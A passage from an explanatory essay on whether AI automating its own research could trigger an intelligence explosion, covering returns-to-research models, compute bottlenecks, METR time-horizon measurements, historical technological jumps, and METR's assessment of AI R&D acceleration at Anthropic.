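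These are middle estimates with very wide ranges. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for the last human-only gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. It is more useful for showing what the argument requires, which is that AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

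### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in an analysis published through the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the mines, building sites and factories that produce more chips. The table gives their very rough estimates. "Room to grow" is how much each loop could multiply effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software) before it reaches physical limits.

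| Loop | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model, less to adjust one | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 100,000 times |

They expect AI to automate the loops in this order because software work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on their own software work. They expect the software loop to be the first and fastest, but they are least sure about it. Their estimated chance of acceleration rises to 75 percent when chip technology is added, and to 90 percent with all three loops. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

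Chip production gets the highest chance because it depends less on new ideas. If robots can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many more. That alone keeps the growth rate steady, and any improvement in their design makes it rise. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective computing power could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times faster than now. They point out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, within days.

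How the acceleration would look from outside depends largely on which loop drives it. If software alone isn't enough, AI progress could continue at about its 2020–2024 pace for some time and accelerate only as factories multiply. Everyone could watch that happen, and many countries would take part. A software explosion needs only the chips that already exist, most of which are in the United States. It could be over in months, with one company far ahead of the rest. So the old story of a single winner depends mostly on the software loop.

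### Millions of researchers on the same chips

On September 28, 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better software alone might cause an intelligence explosion, and that governments should prepare for one. The more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

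Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of the last few years, so they don't dispute that AI has developed gradually.

Chan and colleagues start from the number of researchers, which is in the thousands at the leading companies. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and on one set of AI research tasks a model used about 500,000 tokens for what would take a person up to a working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would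 use all of this computing power for research and none for customers.

Some observers see AI tools in human-directed research as no more dramatic than the modern programming languages that replaced machine code, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chan and colleagues accept that feedback loops are common in technology, since better chips have long run better software for designing chips. But they think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. If AI does a tenth of the research, a better AI speeds up only that tenth, but if it does all of the research, each improvement speeds up the whole process.

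### When growth speeds up

Economists have an equation for this. Let *A* be the level of AI software, for example how much work an AI does per unit of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. (In Bostrom's formula, *R* stood for recalcitrance.) The growth rate of *A* is

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c R*^λ *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once *A* has doubled.

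While people do the research, *R* grows because companies hire. If *R* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually does too. The growth rate of *A* is constant only when the rise in *R*^λ exactly offsets the fall in *A*^(−β), which happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *R*. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

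The equation therefore predicts a smooth exponential curve before automation, whether or not an explosion follows. The curve is informative only when compared with the effort that produced it.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

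The table shows three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months. Ten doublings multiply *A* by about 1,000.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |

With *r* = 1.5, β is 2/3. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so the next doubling takes 79 percent as long. An endless series of these doublings would take 29 months in total, which gives the same kind of vertical line as Solomonoff's speed explosion. With *r* = 0.7, β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

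### How large the returns are

Because AI has never done all the research, estimates of *r* come from years when people did it. Chan and colleagues used work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Averaged across these areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

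The speed in that example depends on an unusually high λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Standard models keep λ at or below 1 to account for some duplicated work. With the same *r* and λ = 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on λ.

The evidence doesn't rule out values below 1, which would mean no explosion. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90 percent intervals include such values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compiles published results, including a central estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

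Estimates of *r* could be biased in either direction. Computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have needed the extra chips. In that case, *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Recent headcounts may also understate research effort, because AI was already helping, which would make *r* look too high. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and the possibility that one brilliant researcher can achieve what no number of mediocre ones can. *r* also can't stay above 1 forever, because software and chips have physical limits.

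### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, unless careful thought could replace some of the experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly they responded to the change in relative prices. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power can largely replace each other. If it is zero, research needs them in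 fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, which have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

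The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion on fixed hardware:

| Researchers and computing power | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Largely replace each other (σ above 1) | *r* above 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | *r* × (1 − γ) above 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Need each other (σ below 1) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

If γ is one third in the middle case, *r* has to be above 1.5. The last condition is very unlikely to hold, because if ideas got easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

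The data for the pessimistic result is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they didn't know how much computing power each company used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they admit the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

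Supporters of the software loop reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* bases this argument on past efficiency gains. Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and attributes about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms. But those gains came while experiments were growing. And if each experiment has to match the newest models, a better algorithm doesn't let the company run more experiments, because it also makes those models more powerful.

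The disagreement is therefore over whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better AI researchers might learn to do so more often. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say only more data can settle the question.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The superhuman coder that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe speeds up coding about 100 times but research only five times, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results. If only coding got faster, it would have to take up four fifths of research time at the start to make research five times faster. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also count gains from reorganising research once code takes almost no time to write.

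Tadepalli builds this obstacle into the *r* model. In the simple version, enough mediocre researchers can always match an excellent one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

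An explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Research doesn't have to become fully automatic in this model, as long as the part that needs humans shrinks quickly enough.

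Tadepalli compared the growth of AI efficiency, meaning how much AI can do with the same computing power, with the growth of research staff at the leading companies. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and staff by a factor of about 2.4. Measured in doublings, the ratio of these rates is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI completes 50 percent of the time. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from extra computing power, Tadepalli calculated returns on capability of 3.45, well above 1.

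Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs across the range of published evidence. In 49 percent of them, both conditions held and an explosion followed. In 37 percent only efficiency fell short, in 7 percent only capability did, and in the remaining 7 percent both did. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

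Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on the chosen input ranges. The figure is close to the 50 percent that Davidson and colleagues gave the software loop, but theirs was a rough judgment made by another method, so the match means little. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is right, an explosion could fail even in simulations where both conditions hold.

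The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely obstacle to an explosion, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Public discussion mostly follows capability, through benchmarks and time horizons, so an outsider could see capability rise steeply for years and still not know whether an explosion was possible.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Text from the Internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, so developers increasingly train models on problems where a computer can check the answer. AI research has many such problems, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive tests in the real world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the broad ones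 that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could advance far beyond the broad ones. The paper's rough estimate is that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

### The time between generations

In the case with *r* = 1.5, the fifth doubling takes 2.4 months, while a large training run can take three months or more. For progress to keep accelerating after that, each run would have to bring more than one doubling, runs would have to get shorter, or companies would have to get most of their gains from adjusting models they had already trained. All three are possible. More efficient training, for instance, shortens the run needed to reach a given quality, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows the limits of such methods.

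*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how this delay affects the mathematics. The equation for *A* treats feedback as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. But an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If every generation of AI takes the same time to develop, AI capability can't become infinite by any date, however much each generation improves on the last. Only a limited number of generations fit into the time available, and each adds a finite amount. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many generations, so the time per generation has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Solomonoff's explosion meets this condition because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Real training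 runs almost certainly can't keep getting shorter like that.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming vertical. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, the increasing rates alone wouldn't show that it was heading for a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil preferred an equation without a singularity, in which d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* log *A*. *A* then grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. He doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

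Ord considers a different course quite plausible, in which AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations falls and growth speeds up, until that time can't get any shorter. Progress then continues exponentially at a much higher speed and levels off as the AI approaches some limit. Someone living through the second stage would have trouble telling it from the start of a true singularity. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later, because slow growth can give way to much faster growth.

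This doesn't reassure Ord about safety. If AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

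## Whether AI capabilities have arrived in jumps

The record of AI progress so far can show whether capabilities have arrived in jumps, but not what will happen once AI does the research. Supporters of continuous progress say capabilities have not arrived in jumps, relying partly on the claim that jumps are rare in other technologies. When AI Impacts first called jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate rare, it had verified only about five, but its fuller study found many more.

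### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts kept extending its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) until 2020. Its researchers collected inventions that might have been sudden, partly by offering a bounty for suggestions. They then chose a measure for each, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data.

They compared each new record with the old trend and expressed the gap in years of earlier progress. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They called a jump robust if they judged the old trend clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

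Of the 38 trends they examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
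| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
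| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The researchers were looking for jumps, so 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than an average. Even so, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought. On average, they accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in a trend. The rarity of jumps is therefore a weaker argument for continuous progress than it seemed in 2018.

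Some of these jumps were on measures that hardly mattered. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as its size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including moderate ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on the things people are really trying to improve.

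Transatlantic flight is a better example for the other side. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. But until a plane could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the ocean, this progress didn't affect the record for crossing it. The first plane with enough range was about four times as fast as the best ship, so steady progress in the speed of planes produced a jump in the speed of ocean crossings. Grace thinks the intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, and that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

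The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed a curve that rose towards infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The singularity implied by that curve never came, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

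Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, had risen by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called this link a quick observation that needed checking. If the link is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

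The study included only two trends in AI, chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the deep learning boom, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. But ten years is a strange standard for a field that moves as fast as AI, as METR's data shows.

### Measuring AI in human working time

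Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that an AI completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

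chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The fall can be quite gradual. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about half a day, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that it succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about an hour.

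An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do any job for a day. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. People often misread the figures, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely they circulate as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at very different levels.

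Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more long tasks, the speed-up is clearer:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure in the last row depends on few models and on the choice of tasks, since the old task set gave 109 days for the same period. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

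METR's newest results don't show a jump yet. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

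METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

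AI progress has sped up since about 2024, but without an obvious jump at the time. In AI Impacts' study, only one trend in fifteen changed pace that way. The speed-up still surprised people who were watching the trend closely. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this guess was much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

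### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos

The next big step is the best candidate for a jump. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At a doubling time of 105 days, which falls between METR's two recent figures, going from 12 hours to 16 takes log₂(16/12) = 0.42 doublings, or about 44 days of progress. Going from 12 hours to 55, the top of the interval, takes 2.2 doublings, or about 230 days.

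Anthropic announced Opus 4.6 and Mythos about 60 days apart, so Mythos was slightly behind the trend by the lower figure and about 170 days ahead by the higher one. At the bottom of the interval, Mythos would be worse than Opus 4.6.

None of these comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But at this pace, a ten-year jump would take 35 doublings and bring the horizon to more than 100 million years of full-time work, so no plausible AI could meet the threshold, however suddenly it arrived. Even a one-year jump would be dramatic, raising the horizon from 12 hours to about 133, or more than three working weeks.

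METR's test could not have measured such a jump. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even for Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit of 55 hours for Mythos is some evidence against a one-year jump, but the test had few tasks hard enough to detect one.

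Mythos looked more sudden on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that version, Mythos made about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders who converted the score to Epoch's scale found that it was on trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index includes more coding and other tasks for AI agents.

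A reader of Todd's post gave a simpler explanation, which is that both charts use Anthropic's scores and the conversion was meant to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the charts differ because they compare Mythos with different predecessors. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so the same model could be a leap for Anthropic and an ordinary step for the industry. That would be evidence against a jump in the technology, though Anthropic's leap would still matter to anyone worried about one company pulling ahead.

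We can't tell from the time horizon which of these readings is right. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that Mythos should have a horizon of about 40 hours, which is 182 days of progress, or the same six months. METR's interval includes both the 182 days and the 44 days.

Todd considered four possible explanations for the jump, if it was real: chance, an unusually large increase in training, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and researchers working much faster with AI's help. He thought the first two most likely. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend. A company can't make its models five times larger every two months, so a jump caused by size would not recur that often.

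Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up also depended heavily on which model it treated as the start of the new trend. Starting with Opus 4.5 gave 1.86 times the old rate, and starting one model later gave 4.28 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later put the company's rate of improvement at about twice the old one, close to the lower estimate. Mythos therefore now looks more like an early point on a steeper trend than a single jump.

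All of these comparisons assume that equal distances on the scale mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of 3.6 hours. If one counts hours instead of doublings, the four-hour increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos was larger than all the progress from 2019 to GPT-5. METR counts doublings because an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line. The better fit justifies counting doublings to forecast the next horizon, but it doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of ability.

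### What an average can hide

A time horizon summarises hundreds of results, so it can rise smoothly even if individual tasks suddenly go from impossible to easy. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If models went overnight from always failing to always succeeding at each of 228 tasks, but on a different date for each task, the average success rate would still rise in steps of less than half a percentage point.

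Researchers have debated whether AI capabilities arrive in jumps under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved steeply. Some people took this as a warning that the next model might suddenly be able to do almost anything.

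Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If errors on the digits are independent, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 70 to 99 percent will earn the mark about 90 percent of the time, up from about 3 percent. Anyone grading digit by digit would see steady improvement.

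Evidence of steady improvement is a good answer to the claim that something mysterious happens inside large models. It is less reassuring about the models' effects, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Steady improvement helps only if someone measures it and knows what level the task requires.

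A curve can also be smooth because of how it was calculated. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that AI had shown "no inflection point" up to 2025, using a chart in which a model's average prediction error fell steadily. He calculated the errors by applying a known formula to the growth in training computation, so the line could bend only if that growth changed. Even a similar curve based on measured errors would be little evidence about particular skills.

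For its November results, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A design can be useless for many reasons, so models might fix most of these problems one by one while the count of useful designs stays at zero. The count may then rise quickly once the remaining problems are fixed.

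### The olympiad forecasts

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term prediction that would separate their views. They found one in the question of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability Christiano had, so it should double the odds that Yudkowsky's way of forecasting is the better one. Someone who started with no preference would now give it a two in three chance. Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50, a similar change in odds.

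The result showed that Christiano's picture of steady progress had made him too confident about its speed, but it didn't show a jump. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold, although people had to translate the problems into formal language first and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Yudkowsky hadn't expected a gold either, since even 16 percent is a low probability. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI was improving somewhat faster than before on software tasks, but without "any very large jumps".

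The forecast also had little to do with the main disagreement, which is about what happens when AI takes over AI research. Two people can make different forecasts of how AI will do in a school mathematics contest because one knows more about the problems.

### Famous problems in 2026

In 2026, AI began to solve problems that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solutions, and progress on these did jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

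By AI Impacts' method, this was a moderate jump of over 33 years, because more than 34 years of progress at the previous rate happened in half a year. That is a clear break from the old trend. The gain came from several models over some months, so a weekly count would show a steep climb with a few large steps.

One of those steps came on October 6, when OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63 percent of the results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's decision to publish everything together explains why the results appeared on a single date, but not how many there were.

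Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, where a single case is enough to refute a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These counts don't support playing down AI's results by saying it is just good at finding counterexamples.

Progress could be smooth on METR's tasks and sudden on open mathematical problems because open problems are the ones left after mathematicians have solved the easier ones. An AI can improve steadily for years below the level of the best mathematicians without solving any of them, just as early aeroplanes added nothing to the record for crossing the Atlantic. Once it passes that level, it becomes able to solve many of them at about the same time, and the developer can run copies of the model on all of them.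 AI Impacts was right that cheap copying can't start a jump, but in this case it made one much larger.

This helps the case for a sudden break more than the olympiad did, because AI crossed a threshold at the limit of human ability and then produced a burst of results that few people had expected. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had the field to itself, and the ability followed years of weaker mathematical AI, including the two olympiad results, so crossing such a threshold need not involve a lone leader or an ability without precursors.

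A jump in the number of solved problems can come before any jump in their practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find some. The most famous result came six weeks later, on November 20, when the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude models that the company was using internally.

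## What has been measured inside AI companies

Anthropic's internal models matter to the dispute over an intelligence explosion because the company's researchers use them, often before release, to build the next models. If AI already speeds up that work, new models should be improving faster than the old trend predicts. For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge whether AI was speeding up the work from the productivity figures that AI companies chose to publish about themselves. In November, METR published a study based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

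### Code counts and staff polls

According to Anthropic's June figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company accepts into its systems, and a typical engineer there adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

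These figures don't measure the speed of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. An engineer who used to spend half the week on code, and now writes it eight times faster, would finish the same work in 56 percent of the time, which makes them only about 1.8 times faster overall.

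Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the claim would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical staff did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report.

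By October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, this is the average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even if staff were right about their own speed, the company's models could be improving at much less than twelve times the previous rate, because quickly coded experiments still have to wait for chips and may all fail.

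### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR therefore looked mainly at how fast the models themselves were improving. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, its staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

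METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
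| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

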